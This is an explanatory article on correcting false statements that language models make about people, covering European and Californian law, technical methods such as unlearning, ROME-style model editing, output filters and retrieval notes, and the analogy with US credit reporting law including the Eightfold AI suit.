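On March 18, the Court of Rome (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The Garante had opened its case in January 2024, and on February 15 Ireland's data protection authority formally recognized OpenAI's Dublin company as its European establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge, Damiana Colla, found no legal basis for that distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending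 case moves to the new lead authority unless there has already been a final decision.

Colla did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections, so the judgment leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds her reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap in the period after a product's launch. A company could release a chatbot first, open a European office later and leave the earlier investigations to a new regulator.

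Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, the Polish one after a security researcher complained about invented details of his biography. As of March 2026, the annulled Italian decision was the only final one to come out of the investigations, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The two publishers in Munich went to a civil court instead and got an injunction against Google the same year they sent their letter.

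### California's right to correct

*Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (Bloomberg Tax, August 2024) reported that Hamburg's position could divide American and European regulators. A month later, California took the opposite position. Assembly Bill 1008 amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, to make clear that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. A provider in California would therefore find it hard to argue that a model falls outside the law because it consists of numbers.

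Since 2023, the same Act has given Californians a right to correct inaccurate personal information held by businesses above a certain size. A business has 45 days to respond, which it can extend once by another 45, and must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to correct the information. Under the state's regulations, the business must consider all the circumstances and may refuse if the information is more likely than not accurate. If the business was not the source of the information and has no documents to support it, the person's statement that it is wrong may be enough to establish that.

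That last rule resembles credit bureaus' duty to delete what they cannot verify. It could help people correct false AI statements about themselves, since a provider will seldom have a document that supports an invented crime. But a provider might reply that it *was* the source because its own model wrote the statement, a situation the regulations were not written to address.

The Act also excludes much publicly available information, such as facts from government records and widely distributed media. This exclusion could cover an accurate news report, but it is unlikely to cover an accusation that no newspaper made. The 2024 amendment does not specify how to correct a model, so the practical difficulties are the same as in Europe.

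A Californian whose request fails can complain to the state's privacy agency or the attorney general but cannot sue under the Act, which allows private suits only over certain data breaches. People who dispute a credit entry directly with a bank face the same limit.

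## Experiments in changing what a model says

Neither the GDPR nor California's law specifies how a provider should correct a model. Researchers have tried several methods, mostly on small models whose weights anyone can download. A provider can retrain the model on better text, adjust its existing weights, check answers before users see them, or give the model a correction along with the question.

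To compare these methods, suppose that Daniel Smith Sr. testified in a fraud trial against his former employer, a fictional company called Lakeside Motors. A chatbot tells people that he was the defendant. He complains, and the provider agrees that he was a witness.

### Training again on corrected text

The provider could correct its training text and train a replacement model from scratch. If a newspaper had wrongly called Smith the defendant, the new model would not be trained on that mistake. But the provider would have to process all the other text again to correct a few sentences. Thede, Roth and colleagues note in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025) that Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

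Staufer mentions a variant that takes less computing, in which the developer divides the training data into parts so that a correction requires retraining only on the part that contained the error. The developer has to divide the data before the first complaint arrives.

Removing errors from the training data does not guarantee that a model will be accurate. Training takes text in random order, so two models can memorize different things from the same collection. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that a provider has to test the model itself and can't judge it by its training data. If the newspaper had correctly called Smith a witness and the old model had confused the roles, a new model trained on the same article could make the same mistake.

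### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. The provider puts the articles that call Smith the defendant in a "forget set" and text the model should still be able to use in a "retain set". One common approach is to train the model further so that the text in the forget set becomes less probable, while training it normally on the retain set to limit the damage.

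This costs much less than retraining, but most methods provide no proof that they worked. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, traces of the data may remain, there is no standard way to check, and the model may get worse as the provider removes more. Someone who can query the model before and after unlearning may even be able to reconstruct the removed text by comparing the two versions.

Unlearned facts can also come back when a company compresses the model, storing each weight with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 different values. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both numbers round to 0.5, so compression erases the change.

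In tests on a Llama 2 model, *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that many unlearning methods make changes too small to survive four-bit compression. Eight-bit compression mostly preserved the changes. One method's changes also survived four-bit compression, but methods of that kind make a model forget by making it much less useful in general.

Newer methods hold up better under compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) and *KUDA* (2026) describe methods whose effects largely survived four-bit compression. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that achieved a similar improvement by disturbing only about 0.1 percent of the weights. Further training can also bring removed information back, as it did in several studies that Staufer cites. A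 provider should therefore test the compressed version that people will use, and test it again after each later round of training.

Magnussen and Böhme point out that unlearning methods delete or suppress personal data without replacing it with correct data. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, Smith would get only half of what he wants, because the model would stop calling him the defendant but would not learn that he was a witness.

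### When there is nothing to remove

If the model has memorized a true fact, such as Smith's old phone number, the provider knows exactly what to remove. It can search the training text for the number and measure the probability the model assigns to it before and after unlearning. If the model then gives no number, the provider has fulfilled the request.

Zhang and colleagues note that a model may fabricate a statement without having trained on any false text. Every article about the Lakeside trial may have correctly called Smith a witness. Removing those articles would mean losing accurate journalism, as would removing Martin Bernklau's court reports. If the model also invented the trial, as ChatGPT invented the murders it attributed to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the provider has nothing to put in the forget set.

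Suppressing one false answer can also make another more likely. Suppose the model completes "In the Lakeside trial, Daniel Smith was" with "the defendant" 40 percent of the time, "an accomplice" 30 percent, "a witness" 20 percent and something else 10 percent. If the provider eliminates "the defendant" and the other answers keep their proportions, "an accomplice" rises to 50 percent and "a witness" to 33 percent. The provider would have removed the wording Smith complained about, but half the completions would still be accusations.

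A more promising way to reduce fabrication is to make the model decline to answer more often. Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalizing wrong answers about people more heavily in the later stages of training, or training the model to refuse questions about people who aren't famous. This could protect Smith before anyone discovers what the model would say about him, but it would also withhold true answers about him. Magnussen and Böhme have not yet tested either idea.

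### Rewriting one fact in the weights

Model editing changes selected weights so that a model states a different fact. The editor supplies the replacement, in this case "witness". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and each of the model's layers turns that vector into a new one. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all the vectors. They then added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the correct answer, Seattle, less likely. With the noise still in place, they restored one vector at a time to its recorded value.

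Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from a component called the MLP, which processes each token separately.

ROME treats one weight matrix in that component as a store. A key goes in, a vector that represents the subject. A value comes out, a vector that represents what the model associates with the subject. The edit makes Smith's key retrieve a different value, in three steps:

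1. **Find the key.** The program places "Daniel Smith" after 50 short random pieces of text, records the vector at the last token of the name each time, and takes the average.
2. **Find the value.** It searches for a vector that would make "witness" the likely completion if the layer produced it. The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Daniel Smith is a", to protect its other associations with him. So far, no weight has changed.
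3. **Change the matrix.** The program calculates

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | The layer's matrix before the edit |
| Ŵ | The same matrix after the edit |
| k∗ | The key, which represents Daniel Smith |
| v∗ | The new value, which leads the model to write "witness" |
| Wk∗ | What the layer produces for Smith before the edit |
| C | A summary of the keys already in use, KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys. ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text |
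| C⁻¹ | The inverse of C, which steers the change away from commonly used keys |
| ᵀ | Turns a column of numbers into a row |
| Λ | The gap between the new and old values, scaled so that the edit closes it exactly |

Multiplying the new matrix by k∗ cancels the denominator and gives v∗. Many matrices map k∗ to v∗, and ROME's formula gives the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least, measured by squared error.

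For example, let every vector have two numbers, and let C be the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula. Smith's key is (1, 0), and the layer turns it into (2, 0), which stands for "defendant". To change that output to (0, 2), for "witness", the edit uses a Λ of (−2, 2). The output for someone with the key (0, 1) stays the same, because that key has no overlap with Smith's. But if someone's key is (0.8, 0.6), their output shifts by 0.8 times Λ, or (−1.6, 1.6).

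This could be a serious problem for people who share a name. ROME derives the key from the name alone, so another Daniel Smith would have nearly the same key and presumably receive the same correction, even if he really was a defendant. Meng and colleagues tested side effects on similar subjects with different names, which is an easier case.

ROME adds a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this structure can help identify the edited layer. An auditor with access to the weights might therefore be able to check whether a provider had made a promised edit.

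Meng and colleagues mostly inserted false facts that GPT-2 XL could not have learned in training, so that they could be sure a new answer came from the edit. In 7,500 tests, the new answer became more probable than the old one essentially every time with the original prompts and 96 percent of the time with reworded prompts. The old answer should have stayed more probable for similar subjects, and it did in 75 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent before the edit.

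One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. As intended, the model applied the edit beyond its original wording, but it also made up a medical career for Curie. An edited model could likewise call Smith a witness and then invent his testimony.

### Do the edits hold?

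ROME's edits work in only one direction. After the provider changes "Daniel Smith was the defendant", the model may still answer "Daniel Smith" when somebody asks who the defendant was. Meng and colleagues say that correcting both directions takes two edits. To make the second, the provider would have to know who the real defendant was.

When a fact is edited, the facts that depend on it should change too. If Smith was only a witness, he did not go to prison after the trial. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits from 5,000 edits and their consequences. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, for example, the model should also name Prince as that man's brother and give the same answer when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson". Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.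 They tried three editing methods on five models and found that the methods often changed the edited fact but failed on most of the related questions. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

Editing methods, including MEMIT, still scored well on the edited facts themselves. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) then tested six methods on questions that models had answered wrongly. Under realistic conditions, the methods corrected an average of 38.5 percent of the errors, compared with about 96 percent in earlier studies.

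Much of the gap came from a testing practice called teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains in detail. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with "Maria". The test replaces "Maria" with "Horacio" and has the model predict the next token. This makes "Coppola" easy to predict, and the model gets partial credit. A chatbot continues from its own words, so one wrong token can make the rest of its answer wrong.

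The older tests also cut off each model's answer at the length of the correct answer. Without the cutoff, edited models often gave the right answer but kept writing, which could make the full answer wrong. For example, the correct answer for when April Fools' Day ends was noon on April 1st, but one model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The average of 38.5 percent is low partly because two of the six methods did very badly under realistic conditions, but ROME and MEMIT each corrected more than half of the errors.

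But a provider will receive more than one complaint, and every edit changes weights that earlier edits depend on. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, the success rate fell to about 10 percent on average, and the models also lost most of their correct answers to unrelated questions. Thede and colleagues tested edits based on real changes to the Wikidata database and found that ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits.

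More recent methods were designed for long series of edits. One of these is GLIME, presented by Jung, Son and Lim (2026) in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*. It retrains the model on some earlier edits while making a new one, and keeps the new change away from directions in the weights that earlier edits used. It also trains on examples of good and bad answers to unrelated questions, to preserve the model's general writing. The table compares GLIME with AlphaEdit, an earlier method for repeated editing, and with older results, including one for a method called MEND, reported in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025).

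| Method | Number of edits | Lenient scoring | Free answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (refined version) | 1 | 98.7% | 69.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| MEMIT | 1 | 96.7% | 64.9% | Yang and colleagues |
| ROME (refined version) | 1,000 in a row | 3.4% | 0.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| MEMIT | 1,000 in a row | 0% | 0% | Yang and colleagues |
| MEND | 1,000 at once | 51.5% | 1.8% | *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* |
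| AlphaEdit | At least 1,000 in a row | 91.2% | 60.4% | Jung and colleagues |
| GLIME | At least 1,000 in a row | 93.7% | 83.0% | Jung and colleagues |

(The studies used different questions and scoring rules, so the comparison within a row is safer than the comparison between studies.)

The early collapse was therefore a weakness of particular methods and doesn't rule out editing in general. GLIME scored 80 percent on reworded questions and took about nine seconds per edit on a single graphics card, compared with 28 for MEMIT. It remained fairly stable over 5,000 edits in a separate test, and *HiEdit* (2026) describes another new method that outperformed older ones over 8,000 edits. But GLIME still failed on about one edit in six. It correctly answered only 18 percent of questions that combined an edited fact with another fact, and scored 38 percent on leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

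Even when an edited model answers an open question correctly, the change may be superficial. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 facts in a Llama 3 model and then offered it the old and new answers as multiple-choice options. After editing with a method called RLEdit, the model gave the new answer to 72.5 percent of open questions but chose it in only 41.9 percent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33.7 percent for the unedited model. With another method, AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to 78.0 percent of open questions and chose it in 79.4 percent of multiple-choice questions.

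AlphaEdit's advantage disappeared when the model also received a passage supporting the old answer, and the model then chose the new answer only 5.9 percent of the time. Smith could have the same problem if a chatbot with edited weights searches the web and finds a page that still calls him the defendant.

Reversing a correction is also difficult. Gu and colleagues replaced the new facts with false ones and then edited the new facts back in. AlphaEdit's score recovered only to 56.8 percent. If a provider accepts a mistaken complaint and later wants to restore the original statement, the second edit may work less well than the first.

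Most of these tests used open models with no more than about eight billion weights. Cohen and colleagues found that larger models handled the consequences of an edit better. Commercial models might therefore do better too, but outsiders can't edit their weights to find out.

### Output filters

Output filters require few resources and take effect immediately. The crudest kind blocks a name. Blocking Smith's name stops any false statement that contains it, however it is worded, but also stops true ones, as Martin Bernklau found.

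A name block also stops answers about other people with the same name. If the filter looks for "Daniel Smith", users can't get an answer about any Daniel Smith, including people who never complained and may depend on being found. The filter that stopped ChatGPT at "David Mayer" did so whichever David Mayer the user meant. The harm is small for a rare name and large for a common one, though nobody seems to have measured it. A filter for "Daniel Smith" would also miss a false statement that calls him "Dan Smith".

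A narrower filter could use a second language model to check whether an answer accuses this Smith of fraud. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers contain the accusation, and that the filter catches 95 percent of those but wrongly blocks 2 percent of the others. It would miss five accusations and block 95, along with 198 harmless answers. About two-thirds of the blocked answers would be harmless, even though the filter's error rates look low. The filter also cannot reliably identify which Smith an answer concerns if the answer contains only a name.

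Grasshoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure, partly because people have found ways around them. Such workarounds matter more when someone is determined to extract a secret than in Smith's case, since a landlord with an ordinary question has no reason to evade a filter. A bigger problem for Smith is that the model may repeat the accusation in different words, as happened to Robby Starbuck.

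### Supplying the correction with the question

A provider can also store a correction as a note, such as "Daniel Smith, born in 1958, of Dayton, Ohio, testified as a witness in the Lakeside Motors trial." When a question mentions Smith, a program finds the note and adds it to the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, and an employee can read, change or delete the note.

Thede and colleagues tested this kind of retrieval with more than 500,000 questions and answers, based on changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. Their program compared each new question with the stored ones and gave the model the two closest matches, with their answers. The model got nearly all the original questions right, 79 percent of reworded ones, and 66 percent of those written in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective. This was much better than any editing method they tried, though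 answers took at most twice as long.

Part of that success was easy, because the program could look up a stored question together with its answer. Scores hardly improved on questions that required two facts. The program found both facts in only about 10 percent of cases, and even then the models often failed to combine them. Scores for older reworded questions also fell as the store grew and the search returned more irrelevant entries.

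In Smith's case, a search by name would not find his note if a user asked, "Who was the defendant in the Lakeside trial?" The question doesn't include his name, so the model could name him before the system searched for the note. The provider could run a second search on the names in the draft answer, but this would add to the delay.

The model may also fail to follow a note that the search finds. When Gu and colleagues gave the unedited Llama 3 model a passage that supported the correct answer, its score rose from 33.7 to 88.5 percent, but it still chose another answer in more than one case in ten. If a search found Smith's note 95 percent of the time and the model followed it 88.5 percent of the time, about 84 percent of answers would reflect the correction.

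A system can also retrieve sources that contradict each other. A passage supporting the wrong answer lowered the same model's score to 14 percent. Gu and colleagues supplied the two kinds of passage separately, so their results don't show which a chatbot would follow if it received Smith's note and a false article together. Removing the false article from the search results would be safer than relying on the model to choose correctly.

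Retrieval still does less harm to namesakes than a name block does. The note includes a birth year and a town, which a model can use to tell two people apart. If the model confuses them, it may credit a stranger with Smith's testimony, but users can still find out about the stranger.

The note needs careful wording. If it read "Daniel Smith was not the defendant," the model would bring up the accusation to people who had only asked where he works. Stating what he actually did avoids this, but if the supposed crime never happened, there is no true account of it to give. The note might then have to be an instruction to leave the subject out, which makes it more like a filter.

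### What happens when a new model arrives

Providers replace their models often, and a weight edit does not carry over to a model trained from scratch. Training starts from random numbers, so it produces different weights even when the text is the same. The new model will have a different vector for "Daniel Smith", and its layers may be a different size. Since ROME calculates Λ from the old matrix, adding the resulting edit to a new one would be like applying corrections listed by page and line to a different edition of a book.

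Providers can keep the material from which they made a correction, and some kinds are easier to reuse than others:

| Method | What the provider can keep | What happens with a model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The corrected text | The correction carries over if the provider uses this text again and no new copies of the error enter the data |
| Unlearning | The list of texts to forget | The provider can leave them out of the new training data, but the old change to the weights is lost |
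| Model editing | The list of corrected facts | The provider has to calculate and test every edit again |
| Output filter | The blocking rule | The rule applies at once, but the new model may word the false statement differently |
| Retrieval | The note | The note is available at once, but the new model may be more or less likely to follow it |

A new model might also never make the old mistake, or might make a new one about the same person, so the provider has to repeat Smith's questions before release whichever method it used. If the provider trains the old model further instead of starting again, training begins from the edited weights but can alter them.

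Old models can also stay in use elsewhere. Companies adapt and redistribute models, and Grasshoff and colleagues report that these companies usually know only their direct suppliers and customers. If another company copied the model before the provider edited it, that copy still contains the old weights. Smith might get a correct answer from the provider's chatbot and a false one from a product built on the copy by a company that has never heard of his complaint.

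## Where the comparison with credit files holds and where it fails

Before 1970, credit bureaus defended themselves in court much as AI companies do now, according to James Andrews, a business administration professor at Ohlone College, in *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability* (The Regulatory Review, December 2025). The bureaus described themselves as passive compilers, denied that they had published anything or that anyone had relied on it, and said they could not verify their sources. Courts routinely accepted these arguments. When Robby Starbuck sued Google, the company argued that users had triggered the false statements about him with their own queries, that he could not name anyone who had relied on them, and that its tools were experimental and carried warnings.

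Congress got around the bureaus' defenses by imposing duties that don't depend on what a bureau knew or intended. Andrews takes from this the general rule that responsibility should fall on whoever can verify the data or, if nobody can, on the company that aggregates them. Licensed news archives, academic publishers and medical databases could act somewhat like furnishers, because they keep records and can check them. Text scraped from the web has no accountable source, so the AI company would have to answer for it. Andrews adds that the Act led bureaus to give up unverifiable "character" information from neighbors and employers, without the disruption critics had predicted.

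The history is useful, but it leaves out the partial immunity from defamation suits that the credit bureaus got in return. An AI company could ask for the same exchange. Courts have been less receptive to the old defenses than the comparison suggests, since judges in Delaware and Illinois refused in 2026 to dismiss suits against Google. The better argument for a statute is that few private individuals can afford to sue.

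A bigger weakness is that the proposal treats errors as coming from the data. Most errors in credit files do, but a language model can also make mistakes when all its sources are accurate. Even if a licensed newspaper had verified every one of Martin Bernklau's court reports, Copilot might still have described him as a criminal. Tracing sources therefore helps mainly when a source is false. For other errors, Andrews has to rely on his fallback, which makes the company responsible for what nobody can verify.

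### Six elements compared

| Element | Credit file | Language model without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | An entry that stays the same until somebody changes it | A new answer each time, which may be false in only some cases |
| Source | A named furnisher with a duty to investigate | Scraped text whose publisher has no such duty, or no source at all |
| Matching | Name, address, birth date and Social Security number | Usually a name |
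| Reader | A company with a permitted purpose, which the bureau can identify | Anyone who asks |
| Notice | An adverse action notice after a refusal | Usually none |
| Copies | One file at each bureau | The original model and any number of models derived from it |

The comparison with credit files holds fairly well for investigating a disputed statement but fails for correcting it. Like a credit bureau, an AI provider can check the facts. It can read the record of the Lakeside Motors trial and conclude that Daniel Smith Sr. was a witness, not the defendant. After a reinvestigation, a credit bureau keeps, changes or deletes the entry, and the person can check the result by ordering a new report. An AI provider has no entry to delete, so it can only make the false statement less likely, using one of the imperfect methods that researchers have tested, and then ask the model many times to see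 whether the change worked.

The missing furnisher is a limited obstacle to correcting what AI systems say about people. Only the bank knows whether Smith paid his card bill in March, so the bureau has to ask the bank. But a criminal conviction leaves public records, which an AI provider can look up itself. The provider would struggle to find out why the model called Smith a defendant, but it can decide whether the statement is true without knowing that. Invented accusations may be the easiest to judge under the credit rule that requires bureaus to delete information they can't verify, since nobody can produce a document to support them.

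Matching is a more serious difficulty, because a landlord usually gives a chatbot only a name and perhaps a town. Suppose an applicant is named Daniel Smith, and the chatbot correctly reports that a Daniel Smith in Oregon went to prison for fraud. The landlord assumes that this is his applicant and rejects him. The applicant has no false statement to dispute. He needs the chatbot to make clear that several people share his name. Collecting Social Security numbers would help AI companies tell people apart, but it would also give them a sensitive identifier for millions of people who may never have used their products.

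A bureau may supply a report only for purposes the Act permits, and it must tell Smith who received one. A chatbot provider answers anyone and doesn't ask why. But many providers keep users' conversations under their accounts, so they could search those conversations for Smith's name and send a correction to the people who had asked about him. noyb requested something similar for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. But the search would intrude on the privacy of many users, and it would also turn up questions about other people named Daniel Smith.

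The lack of notice after a refusal is the easiest of these differences to change, because the lender or landlord is responsible for the adverse action notice and could give one without any change to the model. If a lender refuses someone consumer credit because of information from a source other than a consumer reporting agency, section 615(b) of the Act already entitles the person to learn the nature of that information on written request. As worded, this could apply to a chatbot's answer about Smith's finances or character, but it does not apply to refusals of jobs or apartments.

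*Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a survey by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that since January, Illinois employers have had to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. From October 2027, Connecticut employers must name the tool and list the kinds of personal data it analyzes. Applicants learn from such notices that a tool exists, but a copy of what it produced about them would be more useful. People can also ask a chatbot about themselves at any time, which they could not easily do with a credit bureau before 1970. But one harmless answer proves very little about the chatbot's other answers.

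### Models in the dark

The credit system has copies too. Three bureaus may hold the same false entry, and a lender may keep an old report. But a bank that finds its own mistake must tell every nationwide bureau that received it, and a lender normally orders a new report for the next loan. An old copy of a language model, by contrast, can keep producing new answers for as long as somebody runs it.

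When a company adapts a model, a false association can pass into the new version. Grasshoff and colleagues call such derived versions "models in the dark", after a Persian expression for unseen contributors. If a developer releases a model, ten companies adapt it, and ten more adapt each of those versions, there are 111 models in all. The developer may know the first ten companies but not who runs the other hundred models. Smith is in no better position to find out, and if he complains to a company far down the chain, its correction won't fix the earlier models that its version was built from.

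How bad this is depends on how the provider distributes the model. If it offers the model only as an online service, it has to correct the model in just one place. If it supplies copies to particular companies, it can send them the updated version that CNIL expects. If it has published the model for anyone to download, the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to pass on a request for erasure, but Grasshoff and colleagues find no comparable duty for rectification. That gap affects many copies, since people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times.

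Published models could include an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software. Updates would reach companies that use the original model unchanged and agree to install them. They would not reliably correct a version that its owner had trained further or merged with other models, because that version has different weights.

The comparison with credit bureaus holds reasonably well for the most widely used chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini run on their providers' systems, so each provider can change what its users see. The comparison holds less well for models that anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma, which generated some of the statements about Starbuck.

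### Retrieved pages and saved notes

When a chatbot answers from web pages it has looked up, part of the credit dispute procedure applies again. A page is stored text with an address, and it often has a publisher who can check it. If a local newspaper wrongly calls Smith a defendant, he can ask the newspaper to correct the article, and the provider can stop retrieving the page in the meantime. The newspaper's role is then roughly that of a furnisher, although US law does not require it to investigate within 30 days.

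Correcting a cited page helps only when the page is wrong. If Google had investigated only the Wikipedia article cited in the summaries about Jimmy Keene, it would have found nothing to correct. A provider also has to compare the page with the answer.

Saved notes are even closer to a credit file. Some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. ChatGPT, for example, can save a note about a user's job or diet, and the user can easily find and delete a false one. But the same feature can store notes about other people. If a landlord tells his assistant to remember that an applicant called Daniel Smith has a fraud conviction, the note can affect every later answer about Smith. The landlord then has a stored, editable record that Smith cannot see. This is close to the situation Congress addressed in 1970, except that only one landlord reads the record.

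### Does credit reporting law cover AI products?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act does not mention language models, but its definitions depend on what a company does, whatever technology it uses. Roughly, a consumer report is information about someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life that a consumer reporting agency supplies for decisions about matters such as credit, insurance, employment or housing. A consumer reporting agency is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates such information, usually for a fee, to supply these reports to others. These agencies include credit bureaus and firms that check tenants and job applicants. A tenant screening firm is still covered by the Act if a language model writes its reports.

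Companies that run general chatbots probably don't count as consumer reporting agencies. Courts have long asked whether the company that supplied the information meant it to be used for decisions such as those on credit or employment, as Kuehn and colleagues explain. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), which they cite, a Georgia health department turned down a job applicant after a Thomson Reuters database wrongly showed a theft conviction. The Second Circuit ruled for the company, which had forbidden customers to use the database for hiring. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 similarly forbid using ChatGPT's output about a person for decisions on credit, employment or housing. A landlord may ignore that rule, but under the reasoning in *Kidd*, this would not make OpenAI a consumer reporting agency.

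In December 2024, the CFPB proposed to drop this test of intent as part of a rule on data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. Information would have counted as a consumer report if the recipient used it for a decision covered by the Act, even if the supplier had not expected this. The CFPB also wanted "assembling or evaluating" to include gathering, retaining, assessing or altering information about people. Read literally, the proposal might have covered a chatbot provider whenever a landlord used an answer to choose a tenant. That would have closed a gap, but it would also have made a provider's duties depend on what strangers did with its answers. The agency withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025, and said such a rule was "not necessary or appropriate at this time".

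Products that score people specifically for these decisions are much better candidates for coverage under the Act. In November 2024, the CFPB issued a circular saying the Act generally covers scores and dossiers that outside companies produce for employers. In a footnote, it disagreed with the FTC staff's 1997 view that a company doesn't become a consumer reporting agency by selling software that its customers use to compile reports. The CFPB withdrew this circular too, in May 2025, but the statute did not change, so the question went to the courts.

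### The suit against Eightfold AI

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants in California, sued the hiring software company Eightfold AI on January 20, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among the company's customers. The applicants allege that Eightfold secretly collects social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and uses them to rate each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software also attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads the application.

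If these ratings are consumer reports, the applicants should have received several things they say they never got. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that an employer must give notice and wait a reasonable time before rejecting someone because of a report, then give a second notice after the decision. The Act requires a copy of the report with the first notice, so the applicant has a chance to correct a mistake while the job is still open. Kistler told the New York Times, as quoted by the National Law Review, "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues."

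Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally shared or that its customers provided. Its main legal argument, as summarized in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), is that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. After Eightfold moved the case to federal court, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on August 4. No ruling was public by early December 2026.

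A 2019 decision of the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind her court, gives Eightfold some support. In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*, software from Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, had wrongly indicated that a couple had lost a home to foreclosure. The appeals court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency because it offered the software to show lenders which loans it would buy, not to supply reports to others. But Eightfold's ratings don't serve a comparable business of its own, since employers pay it to help them choose between applicants.

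The case may therefore depend on where the data come from. If Eightfold's software only compares an application with a job description, it does something an employer could do itself, and the comparison with a credit bureau is weak. If Eightfold adds information from elsewhere, as the applicants allege, it looks much like a company that assembles files on people. A ruling against Eightfold at this early stage would not establish what its software does.

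Even a complete victory would solve only part of the problem. An applicant can dispute a wrong employment date just as Smith disputes a late payment, but it is less clear how anyone would prove that the label "introvert" is inaccurate or that a rating of 2 should be a 4. Courts that ask whether an error is "objectively and readily verifiable" would probably allow disputes over the facts behind a rating but not over the rating itself.

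In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, Polenberg (2026) argues that courts should not stretch decades-old consumer reporting laws to cover the developers of such software and should leave the matter to legislators. The law's age is a weak objection, since Eightfold itself accepts that the Act applies to consumer reporting agencies "regardless of the technology they use", in a brief quoted in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Polenberg's argument is stronger on penalties. The Act allows at least $100 for each person affected by a willful violation, so a class of one million applicants could claim $100 million without proving that any rating was wrong. A legislature could require access and correction without exposing a company to that much liability over an unsettled definition.

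### The free speech objection

Applicant scores and credit reports are sold privately to customers. A chatbot also answers questions about senators, trials and wars, and the First Amendment protects statements on such subjects much more strongly. A duty to correct those statements could restrict public debate.

The Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports on businesses, had told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor was bankrupt. A teenage employee had confused the contractor with one of its former workers, who had filed for bankruptcy. The Court let a $350,000 award stand without proof of actual malice, largely because the report concerned a private matter and went to a few subscribers who could not pass it on. That reasoning is harder to apply to an AI system's answer about a mayor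 accused of bribery, because the matter is public and anyone can request the answer.

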